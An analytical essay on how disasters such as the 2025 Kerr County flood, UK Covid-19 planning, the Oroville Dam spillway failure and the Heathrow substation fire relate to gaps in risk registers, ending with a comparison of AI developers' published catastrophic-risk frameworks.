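Before dawn on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River at Hunt, in Kerr County, Texas, rose from about 10 feet to more than 37 feet in little over two hours. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) gives the county's toll as 117 confirmed deaths and two people still missing. At least 135 people died across central Texas, 28 of them at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp by the river.

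Kerr County's emergency plan had rated flash flooding "highly likely", with a "major" impact on public health and safety. *Kerr County plan labeled flash flooding 'highly likely'* (Romero, Glasser and Simpson, 2025) reports that officials signed the plan in November 2015. The legislature's investigators cite a November 2020 version with the same ratings, so officials appear to have confirmed them five years later.

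The county lacked a modern way to warn people. After ten young people from a church camp drowned in the 1987 flood, the Upper Guadalupe River Authority, a local public body, raised its taxes by nearly half to pay for an early warning system. By 2016 the system was out of date. The county's emergency coordinator, Dub Thomas, told the county commissioners that it only flashed lights at river crossings. Click2Houston's *Years of plans, yet Kerr County did not move forward* (2025) recounts that a 2016 engineering study recommended dozens more monitors at low-water crossings, where roads run through the riverbed or just above it.

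News reports give different sums for the grant that the county then requested, mainly because there were several applications:

| Application | Cost of the system | Amount requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| County, 2017 | $976,000 | $731,413 | The state refused because the county had no current hazard mitigation plan |
| County, 2018 | Just over $925,000 | Just over $694,000 | The state refused in March 2020 because other counties had priority |
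| River authority, 2024 | $1 million | $1 million | The state offered a grant of about 5% and a loan for the rest; the authority withdrew |

The 2017 figures come from The Texas Tribune (2025), which treats the 2018 application as a resubmission. Axios' *Why Kerr County lost bid for flood warning funds* takes the 2018 figures from the application itself and, like PreventionWeb, counts two separate requests. In both years the county asked for 75% of the cost, so reports of "about $1 million" refer to the whole system and the smaller sums to the federal share. If either application had succeeded, the county would have paid about $240,000.

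The second refusal reflected limited funds and the state's priorities more than the project's merits. The state had about $1 billion to distribute and had received 565 applications for a total of $4.5 billion. It gave priority to counties covered by the Hurricane Harvey disaster declaration, which did not include Kerr County.

Besides a lack of money, the project faced objections from county officials. Rosenfeld, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Kerr County authorities discussed warning systems at least 20 times since 1987*, found that commissioners discussed a warning system at 20 meetings from 2016 onwards. One commissioner called the project "a little extravagant for Kerr County". Another objected to sirens going off at night, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that the county cut the sirens after such complaints. Several officials thought that the existing custom of telephoning camps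 downstream was enough, although this informal control depended on someone being awake at both ends of the line.

In 2021 the county received $10.2 million in federal pandemic relief, ten times the cost of the warning system. It spent $7 million on radios for the sheriff's department and the fire services, and much of the rest on staff. The radios were a reasonable purchase for a rural county, and The Texas Tribune could not establish whether the commissioners knew that they could use the money for flood warnings. But the warning system did not come up at their meetings after July 2021. If someone had been required to review a risk register entry whenever new money arrived, the commissioners would at least have had to choose between the radios and the warning system.

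By October 2024 the county had a new hazard mitigation plan. It again described the danger, and it estimated that a warning system would cost less than $1 million, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Before Tragedy, Texas Repeatedly Rejected Pleas for Flood Alarm Funding*. Scripps News' *Texas flooding* reports that both the warning system and the sirens were marked "deferred" in a document the county sent to the federal government that year. The river authority withdrew from the state scheme in October 2024.

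The authority then started a smaller project, a central dashboard for monitoring floods. Its board chose a company called Kisters in April 2025 and signed a contract one month before the flood. The price was $58,375 for labour and $14,600 for a year of software (Kofsky, 2025, *Flood risk in Kerr County, Texas, was no secret to officials*). The first project meeting was due in the middle of July.

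Other precautions needed almost no money. The emergency plan required "High Readiness" after a flash flood warning, and suggested steps such as evacuating low-lying areas. The National Weather Service issued a warning at 1.14am, nearly two hours before the river at Hunt began its steepest rise. The investigators found that the county judge, the chief elected official who directs the county's emergency response, was away. Thomas was ill and asleep, and nobody was standing in, although the plan named the fire marshal as next in line. *Kerr County officials failed to follow certain aspects of disaster plan* (The Texas Tribune, 2025) reports that Thomas also admitted to lawmakers that the county had never held a full evacuation exercise.

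"Unmitigated" describes these omissions better than it describes the missing gauges. The county's own plan required a higher state of readiness that night, while no rule required it to buy the warning system by a particular date. Press coverage focused on the million dollars, but an investigator working from the plan would look first at the unstaffed post.

### Every organisation has unfunded entries

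Any register lists more actions than there is money to fund, and most unfunded actions are never missed. This is the obvious defence of Kerr County. ProPublica found that at least 90 local governments in Texas had turned down money from the state fund that offered Kerr's river authority 5% of its project's cost. Kilgore, a city of fewer than 14,000 people, was offered 13% of the cost of a drainage study, and its public works director, Clay Evers, declined. Lawmakers berated Kerr's officials for the same choice.

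The arithmetic supports him. If each of those 90 governments had a 1 in 100 chance each year of a disaster that its project would have reduced, about 86 of them would go five years without one. An open entry is therefore weak evidence of bad management, and reporters who search the files after a disaster will often find one.

So "unmitigated" should describe what happened to an entry without assigning blame. An organisation can be right to postpone action on one hazard because it is dealing with a worse one, even if the first hazard then kills someone. Whether the decision was reasonable depends on what the organisation spent the money on instead, whether it took the cheap partial measures available in the meantime, and whether it reviewed the decision when the evidence or the budget changed.

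The three cases differ on those criteria. At Port Neches the missing action was a routine task, and the official findings do not mention more urgent work that displaced it. NASA was working on a better joint but kept flying the old one as the evidence against it grew. Kerr County had a better excuse than the others for not buying the system in 2018, but it had the least excuse of all for having no deputy on duty.

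Its river authority's refusal of state funding in 2024 is harder to judge. The state offered $50,000 and a 30-year interest-free loan of $950,000. Repayment would have cost about $32,000 a year, or 60 cents for each of the county's 53,000 residents. Local officials doubted that they could repay the loan and feared state sanctions if they failed. Yet after the flood the authority spent $1 million of its reserves on sirens, expecting the state to reimburse it. The authority had that money in 2024, though it may have been set aside for other purposes.

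### Was the Kerr County system worth buying beforehand?

A fair test can use only what officials could have known before July 2025. The expected annual benefit of a warning system is the annual frequency of severe floods, times the deaths in such a flood without the system, times the share of those deaths the system would prevent, times the value placed on preventing one death.

Here is one set of assumptions:

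- **Frequency:** one severe flood in 100 years. Before 2025 the highest level on record at Hunt dated from 1932.
- **Lives at risk:** 20 deaths without the system. This is twice the toll of the 1987 bus disaster, to allow for a night-time flood and for all the building along the river since.
- **Effectiveness:** the system prevents 25% of those deaths.
- **Cost:** $100,000 a year. The $976,000 system lasts 20 years and costs about 5% of its price to maintain annually.
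- **Value of preventing a death:** $10 million, roughly in line with the figures that US federal agencies use.

The system would then prevent 0.01 × 20 × 0.25 = 0.05 deaths a year, worth $500,000, or five times its cost. Changing one assumption at a time shows how far each would have to move before the system stopped being worth buying:

| Assumption | Value used | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
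| Frequency of a severe flood | Once in 100 years | Once in 500 years |
| Deaths without the system | 20 | 4 |
| Yearly cost | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Share of deaths prevented | 25% | 5% |

The county's record limits how low the estimate of flood deaths per year can reasonably go, although a sceptical commissioner might have argued for assuming four deaths per flood, since at least four people died in the flood of 1932. In its 2024 application, the river authority counted about 35 flood deaths since 1932, or 0.38 a year. The assumptions above imply only 0.2 a year, so they already understate the problem. At the historical rate, the system would pay for itself by preventing about one flood death in 38. The engineers' estimates similarly limit the uncertainty about cost.

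Nothing comparable limited the estimate of effectiveness, which could have been 50% or almost zero, so that assumption determines the result. Even if someone had correctly predicted 119 deaths, a system that changed nobody's behaviour would have been a waste of money.

The system in the 2018 application would have detected high water at ten low-water crossings and sent the readings to a radio tower, and local agencies could have used them to update a website. It might have worked well against the most familiar danger, flooded roads, where many of the 35 earlier victims had been in vehicles. It would have done much less for people asleep in cabins, particularly without sirens.

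Camp Mystic evacuated late even though it had internet access and one of its directors, Dick Eastland, had stayed up with a night watchman to watch the weather. At about 1.45am he woke his son Edward, a co-director, to help secure boats and equipment. At about 2.30am, counsellors from the cabins nearest the river reported water coming in, and the directors sent them back with instructions to put down towels. The evacuation began only after a guard radioed for help shortly before 3am. The investigators concluded that until then every camper could have walked the short distance to higher ground. Nobody used the camp's public address system. The camp also had at least 39 adults besides the cabin counsellors, but none had a role in an evacuation.

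Under the camp's written plan, campers were to stay in their cabins during a flood and wait for instructions. State rules required a procedure for evacuating each occupied building, but the camp had passed its inspections, for which the state's policy was to send an inspector trained in food safety. A siren at 2am might have woken the adults and convinced the directors that the danger was real, but the girls might still have waited in their cabins, as the plan required. A river gauge upstream could have shown how fast the water was rising, but only if someone was watching it. An evacuation drill would have taken an afternoon and made any siren more useful.

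Six sirens now stand by the river in western Kerr County, near several of the youth camps. In July 2026, *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (Satija and Grunau, 2026) reported that the rules for activating them were still unfinished, and that the county and the river authority had only just agreed who would own and maintain which parts of the system. The county says its staff can already activate every completed siren, and that the procedures will define who has the authority to do so and under what conditions. Tom Moser, the former commissioner who proposed a warning system in 2016, thinks it is wrong to put up the sirens before working out the rest, but says the legislature wants it done that way.

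Local officials now estimate that a fuller system, with more sirens, road warnings and gauges, would cost at least $14 million, or about $1.4 million a year with the same lifespan and rate of maintenance. On the assumptions used above, it would have to prevent 70% of deaths in a severe flood to be worth its cost. If the 2025 deaths are added to the historical record, the average rises to about 1.6 deaths a year, and the share the system would have to prevent falls to around 9%. That average depends heavily on a single night, so the estimate of the system's effectiveness still matters. That estimate will remain a guess until the county has activation rules and has practised an evacuation.

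## Disasters that fit more than one type

The Key Bridge, the 737 MAX and the Port Neches plant each fit one failure type fairly well. For some other disasters, two careful investigators could read the same records and choose different types. Covid-19 in the UK, the 2017 emergency at Oroville Dam in California and the fire that closed Heathrow Airport in 2025 are good test cases, because official investigators published enough of the underlying records to show which judgement leads to one type rather than another.

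### Covid-19: one register with three readings

From 2005 until the eve of Covid-19, the British government's risk assessments described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. In 2018 officials told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that the yearly chance of a flu pandemic was 3%, because three had occurred in the twentieth century. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which she chairs, sets out the only two reasonable worst cases for infectious disease in the national assessments:

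| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 other casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 101–1,000 deaths; 2,000–10,000 other casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 other casualties |

No assessment included a scenario for a pandemic caused by a new pathogen other than influenza. Covid-19 was such a pandemic, and more than 200,000 people in the UK died.

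The reading closest to Hallett's own is that the hazard was absent. She calls the missing scenario "a fundamental error" by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments. She argues that a larger outbreak was foreseeable because two other coronaviruses had recently caused the SARS and MERS outbreaks, so she disagrees with the several witnesses who described Covid-19 as a black swan.

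An investigator could instead accept that the "emerging infectious disease" entry covered Covid-19. The entry described an unfamiliar infection and assumed that basic contact tracing, which was at least the right kind of precaution, would control it. The hazard would then count as underscored, because the entry's death toll was too low by a factor of about a thousand. The evidence at the time did not support this figure either. The department based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, but its expert committee had advised in 2013 that such a disease was likely to emerge and that beyond this "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested".

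A third investigator could accept the influenza entry, which had the highest rating of all, and conclude that the hazard was unmitigated. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and Hallett found that ministers and officials virtually abandoned it in the first pandemic after it was written. The assessments also stated repeatedly between 2008 and 2019 that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan but received no UK-wide plan, only two interim plans by public health agencies, one for SARS from 2003 and one for MERS from 2014. Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

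The choice between these readings depends on how closely an entry must match the event. The test of precautions helps, but its result varies with the precaution. The influenza entry clearly indicated a need to prepare hospitals, care homes and mortuaries for huge numbers of patients and deaths, so any weakness in those preparations was a failure to mitigate. But neither entry indicated a need for a system that could test, trace and isolate people on a national scale.

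The emerging disease entry did not do so, even though it mentioned contact tracing. Contact tracing does not extend easily from a small outbreak to a large one, unlike the warehouse racks, which work against both a burst pipe and a river flood. If each patient has ten contacts, an outbreak of 2,000 patients leaves 20,000 people to find, which a specialist team might manage over several months. An outbreak of two million leaves 20 million, and the country would need new laboratories, thousands of staff and a way to support people in isolation. An official who prepared perfectly for the smaller outbreak would have built none of this. "Absent" is therefore the best label for large-scale contact tracing, the precaution that the country most obviously lacked.

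The influenza entry might have led officials to the same system if they had treated a flu pandemic as something they could slow down. Hallett found that they planned to cope with the illness and deaths in the scenario, but not to prevent them. Hancock called this a failure of "doctrine". According to the 2019 assessment, its worst case left out response measures because their effect would depend on the virus. That is sensible when scoring a risk before controls, but it was a mistake not to also list controls that might lower the score.

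Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, had already written to the prime minister in October 2013 to say that officials used the assessment only "variably" for decisions about prevention, and he raised the point twice more in 2014. In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment recorded in its minutes that supporting prevention was admirable, but "should not reduce the agility of the document". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only partly agreed with Hancock's criticism, because a government also needs a plan for an outbreak that it fails to stop.

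Katharine Hammond, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended using so few scenarios. She told the Inquiry that no government could plan for everything, so officials used the scenarios to identify general capabilities they could adapt quickly. She said that planning for several kinds of pandemic would have taken too many people, and that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity".

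This is a good reason not to write thirty pandemic scenarios, but a weak reason not to add a third scenario to the existing two. The country also had no large tracing system to adapt. The missing scenario was likely enough to include. There were two serious coronavirus outbreaks, SARS and MERS, in the 17 years before 2019, or about 0.12 a year. Neither became a pandemic, but two cases are too few to show that none ever would. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such small samples, puts the chance that the next outbreak becomes a pandemic at (0 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 1/4. Multiplying this by the yearly outbreak rate gives about 3% a year, the same as the official figure for influenza.

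That estimate is very rough, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the chance would still be about 1 in 3,400 a year, well above the main list's cut-off of about 1 in 100,000.

Choosing a different register would change the label again. Northern Ireland's health department warned in its 2018–19 register that inadequate planning might leave health and social care unable to respond to an emergency. The Inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources to do enough about this, so the hazard there was unmitigated. The Welsh Government's corporate register named pandemic influenza in 2014, but by 2019 its only relevant entry was a "disruption event" meant to cover every kind of civil emergency. The hazard was absent in Wales because that entry was too general to suggest any precaution against a virus.

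### Oroville Dam: considered and ruled out

The California Department of Water Resources owns Oroville Dam, the tallest in the United States, and can release water from its lake through a long, gated concrete chute called the service spillway. If the lake rises too high, water also flows over a concrete weir called the emergency spillway and down a natural hillside to the Feather River. The lake had never risen that high in almost 50 years.

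On 7 February 2017, water got through cracks and joints in the chute and lifted part of the concrete. The flow then eroded the weak rock underneath and tore away more of the chute. Operators closed the gates to inspect the damage while the lake kept rising. They reopened the gates but limited the flow, partly because debris in the river had raised the water level near the dam's power station. On 11 February the lake spilled over the emergency weir. The hillside eroded back towards the weir so quickly that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave. The weir held, and the flow over it peaked at less than a thirtieth of its supposed capacity.

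Three years earlier, a team of 33 people had spent about two weeks on a potential failure mode analysis of the dam. In this exercise, engineers list the ways a dam could fail, describe each as a chain of events and decide which deserve further work. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), the engineers who investigated the emergency, interviewed many of those involved, and one very experienced participant considered the analysis as thorough as any he had worked on. The 2014 team developed 20 failure modes in full and ruled out 31 others, including these three:

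| Failure mode ruled out in 2014 | Main reasons | What happened in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The chute loses its concrete lining and the rock below erodes | The chute was in good condition and the rock "very competent" | The concrete lifted and the rock eroded |
| In an extreme flood, erosion works back from the river to the emergency spillway | The rock was competent and the river three-quarters of a mile away | Erosion on the hillside approached the weir at a much lower flow |
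| Debris from the emergency spillway blocks the river | A blockage was unlikely and would not make the dam fail | Debris from the damaged chute raised the river and threatened the power station |

The first two decisions depended heavily on a geological judgement that the department's own files contradicted. In 1962 its geologists had found deep, irregular weathering and advised protecting the rock wherever erosion would be critical. The final geological report left out their detailed borehole logs and opened with a description of hard, fresh rock. In 2005, after outside groups questioned the emergency spillway, a department geologist concluded that it stood on "bedrock that will not erode". The data attached to his memo came from beneath the weir rather than from the hillside, and even those data showed deep weathering. A 2009 study then assumed that only the top three or four feet could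 erode, although a table in the same study listed weathered material down to 36.5 feet.

The geologist who wrote the 2005 memo was a member of the 2014 team, and his colleagues deferred to his strong opinion. Some of them closely studied maps that marked large areas of badly weathered rock where the chute would later fail. The team does not seem to have reviewed the chute's design drawings or the borehole logs from the hillside.

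The other problem was a narrow definition of harm. Engineers used these analyses mainly to look for ways a dam could release its reservoir uncontrollably. On that definition, water passing over the emergency weir did not count as a failure, because the structure would be "functioning as designed". The team may have been right that losing the chute would not release the lake. But its method did not cover a forced evacuation, just as BP's register for the Macondo well did not cover deaths.

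To classify the case, an investigator has to decide whether a ruled-out failure mode counts as an entry. The hazard was absent if only the 20 developed failure modes count, but underscored if all 51 do. As with a deleted entry, "underscored" is the better answer, because the team thought of a collapsing chute and ruled it out because they misjudged the rock. A remedy for absent hazards, such as a longer brainstorming session, would not have addressed that mistake.

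The label is secure for the chute, because the entry pointed to checking the rock and strengthening the concrete. It is slightly less secure for the hillside. The 2014 team imagined more than ten feet of water pouring over the weir and erosion starting at the river, but did not consider that erosion could start higher up, much closer to the weir. Even so, drilling into the hillside to see how deep the weathering went would have been a sensible response to either scenario.

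A higher rating might not have prevented the emergency. The forensic investigators think it would have led the team to recommend further studies, but that the department would probably not have done them by February 2017, because it had more urgent problems. The hazard might then have counted as unmitigated instead of underscored.

### Heathrow: one fire and several registers

Late on 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at North Hyde, an electricity substation in west London. Within half an hour the whole substation had lost power, along with 71,655 homes and businesses. Heathrow lost one of its three electricity supply points and closed until the following evening. The closure affected 270,000 passengers, according to Travel Weekly's *Kelly Review into Heathrow shutdown says airport made right decisions*.

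The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Britain's electricity supply and demand, investigated for the government. Its *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) identifies the most likely cause as moisture in a bushing, an insulated connector that carries current into a transformer. Almost seven years earlier, in July 2018, an oil sample from the bushing had fallen into the worst category for moisture. Guidance at National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owned the transformer, took such a reading to mean "an imminent fault and that the bushing should be replaced". Staff recorded the reading, but nobody replaced the bushing or took the transformer out of service.

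The sample results served as a register entry because they identified the part, rated its condition and triggered a specific action. Judged by that record, the hazard was unmitigated. But National Grid also gave each transformer a yearly score from 0 (new) to 100 (end of life). This transformer scored 12.7 because the method excluded bushings, which were considered replaceable. Anyone who read only that score would have wrongly concluded that the equipment was in excellent condition.

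Heathrow had its own entry for losing a supply point, rated high impact and low probability. Its engineers knew that reconnecting the affected systems to the other two supplies would take 10 to 12 hours, and on the day it took about that long. Nobody disputes the impact rating, so the question is whether the probability rating was fair.

Heathrow's low likelihood rating was probably reasonable given what the airport could see. The last fire in a working transformer of this type on National Grid's network had been in 2013. The company has 805 transformers, so one fire in about 12 years is roughly 1 in 10,000 per transformer per year, or 1 in 3,200 for a substation with three. Other faults can also cut off a substation, so the true chance of losing supply was higher, but still low. National Grid's moisture reading would have justified a much higher estimate, but Heathrow did not have it. The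 electricity companies, for their part, told NESO that they had not known what losing one supply point would do to the airport. An investigator would call the hazard underscored if they counted evidence held by anyone, but not if they counted only what Heathrow could reasonably have found out.

Heathrow rated the risk fairly but may still have failed to do enough about it. Its register listed two further measures. One was a ring of high-voltage cable that would have made its network more flexible, and the other concerned its inability to run the supply points in parallel. NESO found that the airport had not fully explored or implemented either. If Heathrow's own rules required this work, the hazard was unmitigated. But NESO describes the risk as known and accepted, and cites no rule that required action. If no such rule existed, the closure fits none of the three types, because the airport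 chose to bear the risk.

Heathrow's board commissioned a separate inquiry from Ruth Kelly, a former transport secretary, and her findings, as reported in the press, mostly support the airport. Travel Weekly's *Heathrow vindicated over shutdown for now* quotes her view that the weakness came from 75 years of piecemeal development and had "no immediate fix". Airport Industry-News' *Kelly Review published investigating Heathrow's closure* reports that management had rejected no recent proposal to improve power resilience, and that the projects delayed by Covid-19 would not have prevented the outage.

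Another of her findings weakens the defence. According to the Business Continuity Institute's summary, *The Kelly Review* (2025), people outside the technical team knew less than the team did about how long an outage could last and which systems it would affect. A company can properly accept a risk only if the people accepting it know what it is. If Heathrow's leaders thought they were accepting an hour without power rather than a day's closure, their acceptance is no evidence of a considered choice.

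The third record to examine is one that did not exist. National Grid's corporate register had general entries for loss of supply and for fires at operational sites, but the company had no process for adding up the risks at a single substation. North Hyde had several:

- Two transformers from 1968 stood close together with no fire barrier between them.
- The system meant to suppress a fire on them was out of order by 2022. An assessment in July 2024 made its repair a high priority, and the work was still outstanding when the fire started.
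- National Grid had scheduled basic maintenance on the transformer that burned three times between 2021 and 2024, and each time it fell through.
- A third transformer stood a safe 30 metres away, but it shared a circuit with the one next to the fire, so both went out together.

No regulation required a combined assessment. The combined hazard was absent from the register by the test of precautions, because an entry for "loss of supply" gives no reason to repair the fire suppression before postponing maintenance again. An investigator who accepted the general entries as covering this hazard would classify it as unmitigated.

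| Record | Relevant content | Label | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Grid's oil samples | A reading that called for a new bushing | Unmitigated | Refusing to treat test results as a register |
| Heathrow's risk register | Loss of a supply point, unlikely but serious | Outside the three types | A company rule that required the two further measures |
| A combined assessment of North Hyde | Did not exist | Absent | Accepting National Grid's general entries |

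The choice of register also tends to determine who gets the blame. According to New Energy World, Heathrow responded to NESO's findings by describing "clear and repeated failings" at National Grid and was considering legal action. National Grid pointed to its programme of inspections and maintenance. Either organisation could describe the fire accurately while mentioning only the other's records. In a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government addressed both organisations, promising to hold National Grid to account and adding that the effect on Heathrow's operations "must also come into focus".

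### The objection from interacting causes

Sorting disasters by what happened to a register entry may miss their cause, because a register lists hazards one at a time and disasters often come from several things going wrong together. This objection applies to all three cases.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in systems such as nuclear power stations, small failures will occasionally combine into a disaster even if everybody works carefully. The parts of these systems affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee, and trouble spreads faster than operators can respond. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. If Perrow is right, some disasters cannot be explained by a missing entry, a wrong score or a neglected action.

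Similarly, the Independent Forensic Team that investigated Oroville found that the disaster resulted from an interaction of fairly common physical, human and organisational factors, with no single root cause or simple chain of events. The team criticised the standard analysis for describing every failure as a linear chain, which oversimplifies a system whose parts affect each other.

The most important link at Oroville was between the two spillways. The 2014 team considered damage to the chute and erosion below the emergency weir as separate failures, and did not ask whether a broken chute would force operators to let the lake rise over the weir. During the emergency, managers made this more likely by reducing the flow down the chute on the evening of 10 February. They did so to protect the power station, although the river level beside it was already falling. Geologists and dam safety engineers,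 who had by then read the old records, argued for releasing more water down the chute to keep the lake from reaching the weir.

Such a link can make a large difference to a risk estimate. Under the dam's operating rules, the forensic investigators expected a flood to send water over the emergency weir once in a few hundred years, say once in 450, or 0.0022 times a year. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chute has a 1 in 100 chance of serious damage each year and that half of such failures push the lake over the weir. This adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 a year, which raises the total to about 0.0072, or once in 140 years. An engineer who scored the emergency spillway separately from the chute would have underestimated its use by a factor of about three, even with perfect knowledge of the floods.

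On Covid-19, Hallett distinguishes emergencies that coincide and make each other worse from those in which one sets off the next, and adds that the government's response can itself do damage. A lockdown slows a virus but also closes businesses, and borrowing to support them may leave less money for health care later. The national assessments scored each emergency separately, so they did not trace these effects. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, told Hammond in July 2019 that the method did not capture such connections well enough. She agreed this was worth exploring, but the pandemic began within months. In 2022 a government board noted that there was still no full risk assessment for measures such as lockdowns, although the economy had shrunk by 25% between February and April 2020.

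Listing every combination would not solve the problem, because a register with 100 entries has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, most of which are of no interest.

### How far several labels answer it

Giving an event several labels, one for each register and precaution, answers much of the objection, because the labels identify where an ordinary precaution would have interrupted the sequence. If a disaster needs several failures at once, preventing any one of them is enough, and nobody has to foresee the whole combination. An engineer who replaced the bushing at North Hyde in 2018 would probably have prevented the fire without knowing that the suppression system would break or that Heathrow depended on the substation. The reason for replacing it was already in the company's guidance.

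As with Kerr County's unfunded entries, an unfinished task is weak evidence by itself. In May 2025, 108 of National Grid's 805 transformers were outside their normal maintenance cycle. If these were spread at random, about 35% of substations with three transformers would have at least one (1 − 0.866^3 ≈ 0.35), so an investigator would find overdue maintenance at about a third of such sites even if it never caused a fire. The moisture reading is much stronger evidence because it concerned the part that failed. The broken suppression system is evidence of intermediate strength. NESO could not establish whether a working one would have made a difference, and National Grid thinks an explosive failure would probably have overwhelmed it.

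Some interactions can also be written as register entries. "Damage to the chute forces the lake over the emergency weir" fits on one line and suggests a precaution, which is to find out what the hillside can withstand. An interaction like this counts as an absent hazard. But if investigators could count any combination they learned about afterwards, they could attribute every disaster to an absent hazard. The earlier question about feasible exercises sets a limit. A combination counts only if the organisation could have found it beforehand with a feasible method.

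At Oroville, the team could have connected the chute's failure to the emergency weir without examining all 1,275 pairs of its 51 failure modes. It could have asked what the operators would do after each failure, which for the chute leads directly to the weir. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which reviewed its own methods after the emergency, doubted that its teams would have made the connection either. They usually stopped following a sequence of events once it was clear that the reservoir's water would not escape. At North Hyde, a list of the protections out of service at each substation would have shown the broken suppression system and the postponed maintenance together.

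The answer is less clear for Britain's national assessment. Hallett recommends a full analysis of how different risks combine, but concedes that this may be difficult and expensive. Her Inquiry was also able to study one pandemic in detail, while planners in 2019 had to consider dozens of emergencies that might affect one another. It would be reasonable to expect them to examine how a lockdown would affect the economy only if they had already considered a lockdown as a possible response, so the neglect of prevention made the connected risks harder to see.

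Even a complete set of labels doesn't show how the failures were related. At Oroville, a mistaken view of the rock led the team to dismiss the hazards at both the chute and the hillside, so counting two underscored hazards would count one error twice. The forensic investigators also blame overconfidence, cost pressure and strained relations between the department's engineers and its operations staff. Such causes can weaken many entries at once, and correcting each entry would not remove them, so an investigator has to describe them in words beside the labels.

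The typology has no label for a disaster that fits the purest version of Perrow's argument, in which every register entry is fair, every control works when tested and the system fails anyway. None of these three was of that kind, but disasters with well-documented failures cannot show how common such disasters are.

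## What AI developers write down about catastrophic risk

An auditor of an AI developer has four main kinds of document to work with:

| Document | What it covers | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company's general policy on catastrophic risks | Anyone |
| System card | Test results and safeguards for one model, issued at its release | Anyone |
| Risk report | A periodic assessment of the dangers from the company's models, including those that only its staff use | Anyone, though the company may remove sensitive passages |
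| Internal risk register | Individual hazards, with scores, owners and actions | Staff, and outsiders whom the company admits |

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve that had done so and six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. A company that publishes a framework may still not publish the other documents. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card.

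### OpenAI's framework read as a risk register

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It supplements OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the newer document, covers four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over a model. Here is how it compares with the warehouse's entry for its chemical store:

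| Part of a register | What OpenAI's framework contains |
|---|---|
| Description | A definition of each category, one sentence long |
| Cause | Examples of dangerous abilities, but none of the detailed scenarios that OpenAI says it develops |
| Likelihood | No figure |
| Severity | A general standard, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Action threshold | Three tiers of ability for every category except manipulation |
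| Existing controls | A general list, including encryption, access limits, monitoring and isolated test environments |
| Owner | The companies and committees responsible, but no named owner for each risk |
| Action, cost, due date and status | None |

OpenAI may have the information that would fill these blanks. The company says it estimates the severity and probability of harm in every category except manipulation, so it presumably has ratings. It also describes the document as the public summary of a fuller framework that it maintains for EU purposes. It has a good reason to keep part of a register private, since a dated list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker.

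The tiers describe what a model can do, not how likely an accident is or how much harm it would cause. A tier is like the volume of acid in the tank, which limits how much gas a mix-up could release but doesn't show how likely a mix-up is. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers mostly use such capability thresholds as a substitute for likelihood and severity. Older industries set limits on the risk itself. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

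Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds relative to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. If every model is 20% riskier than the one before and the company accepts each increase, the tenth will be about six times as risky as the starting point (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). OpenAI avoids this problem in its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons by comparing the help a model provides against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

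OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold in its framework when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. But it calls all its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" except those for AI that improves itself. An auditor would have trouble showing that the company had broken a rule it still describes as exploratory.

### How twelve frameworks scored

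Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, compared the twelve published frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each criterion, a framework received one of seven scores:

| Score | Meaning |
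|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the subject |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges the subject |
| 25% | It addresses the subject partially, with few details |
| 50% | It has a structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | It has substantial detail and minor gaps |
| 90% | It is comprehensive and mature |
| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

A company scored lower for saying it "may consider" a measure than for promising to take it. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed it for consistency.

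The median overall score was 18%. The median for risk identification was 16%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere, Microsoft and Naver to 32% for OpenAI. Nine of the twelve companies tracked two to four areas of risk. Almost every company scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, and none scored above 10%. No company published likelihood or severity scores for the risks it had identified.

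These percentages measure written commitments, so a company with good unwritten practices would score badly and one that ignored its own promises could score well. The evaluators also deliberately set a demanding standard. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third, but the evaluators published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. The ranking is still debatable, since Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind, while two other assessments that considered more than the frameworks put Google DeepMind well ahead.

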